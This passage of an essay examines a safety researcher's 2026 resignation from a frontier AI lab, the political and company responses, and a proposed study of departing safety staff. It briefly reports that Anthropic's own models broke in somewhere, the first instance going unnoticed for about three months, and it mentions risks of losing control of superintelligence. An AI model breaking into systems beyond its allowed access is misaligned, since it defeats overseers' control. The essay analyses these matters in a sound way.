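Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and invited other senators to a briefing. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed banning out-of-control model development. Lichtenberg says no earlier warning from the labs had produced such a fast response from both parties.

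But Common Dreams reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced that bill the week before Coxon resigned. Members of Congress were already questioning Anthropic about break-ins by its own models. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office complained that the earliest break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

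The companies had also begun to talk about slowing down. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic called in June for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The staff letter followed in July, and both companies paused some training in August. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards self-improving AI was risky. He favored voluntary steps to slow down, as well as binding rules.

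The day after the post, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He said building superintelligence without better alignment would probably mean losing control of it for good. OpenAI had presumably arranged the appointment before Coxon said anything. Christiano had left the company in 2021 without a public protest, worked outside it for more than five years, and returned with formal power over it that very few people who stayed have had.

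Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, four days after Coxon's post, and told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He probably didn't write the long essay in four days, and he had been making its argument for months. He had already stood apart from the rest of the industry by calling for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The resignation may have affected when Amodei published the essay, or how directly he answered.

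The two men also disagreed about what to do. Coxon said the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and that no private company should begin the final stage of building superintelligence on its own authority. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. In paddo's opinion, Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but proposed the opposite solution, and his agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

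That was a fair description on September 13. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next big training run. The delay was costly, but it fell far short of the ban Coxon had suggested. Nobody outside the company can say how much his resignation contributed to the decision.

On this evidence, Coxon brought a much larger audience to a demand that people inside the companies were already making. That had some value, because politicians who had ignored the July letter could not ignore him. What he said was less useful as guidance, and Forlini (2026) complained that he had left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

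Hubinger and Marks also showed that senior staff at Anthropic could say alarming things in public and keep their jobs, whereas Geoffrey Hinton had felt he needed to leave Google before he could speak freely. But their statements were an easy test of Anthropic's tolerance, because its chief executive agreed with most of them. A harder test would be an employee publicly saying that a particular model was too dangerous to release while the company was preparing to release it.

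### Better data on departures

Public statements can't show how often disillusioned staff leave and say why. An independent organization could find out by confidentially interviewing everyone who leaves a frontier company's safety team, once the company has released them from any promise not to criticize it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people leave in a year, 12 tell the interviewer they no longer believed in the inside-influence argument, and 3 of those 12 have said so publicly. Four people would then have left with that opinion for every one who said so publicly.

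The organization would also need to interview people who stayed, because what those 12 show depends on whether 5 or 100 of their former colleagues agreed with them. It could ask each person whether they had seriously considered leaving in the past year and what decided it. Their reasons for staying might include a company decision they had changed or a mortgage they had to pay. Weisband and Franck kept counting protests for two years after an official resigned. A second interview two years after the first would similarly pick up people who had since changed their minds or become willing to speak.

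All this would show what insiders believe about their work, but they could be sincere and still wrong about its effect. Companies could learn something about that effect by recording, after a safety researcher leaves, how long the post stays empty, whether a replacement finishes the project, and whether the company drops any safeguard it had planned. If replacements usually carried on with little delay, one researcher's decision to join or resign would make little difference, and less than people on either side tend to think. If projects usually ended when the researcher left, the people still there would be doing work that nobody else would do. Whether they should stay would then depend on whether that work makes AI safer and on what else they could be doing, which the later careers of people who left would help to show.
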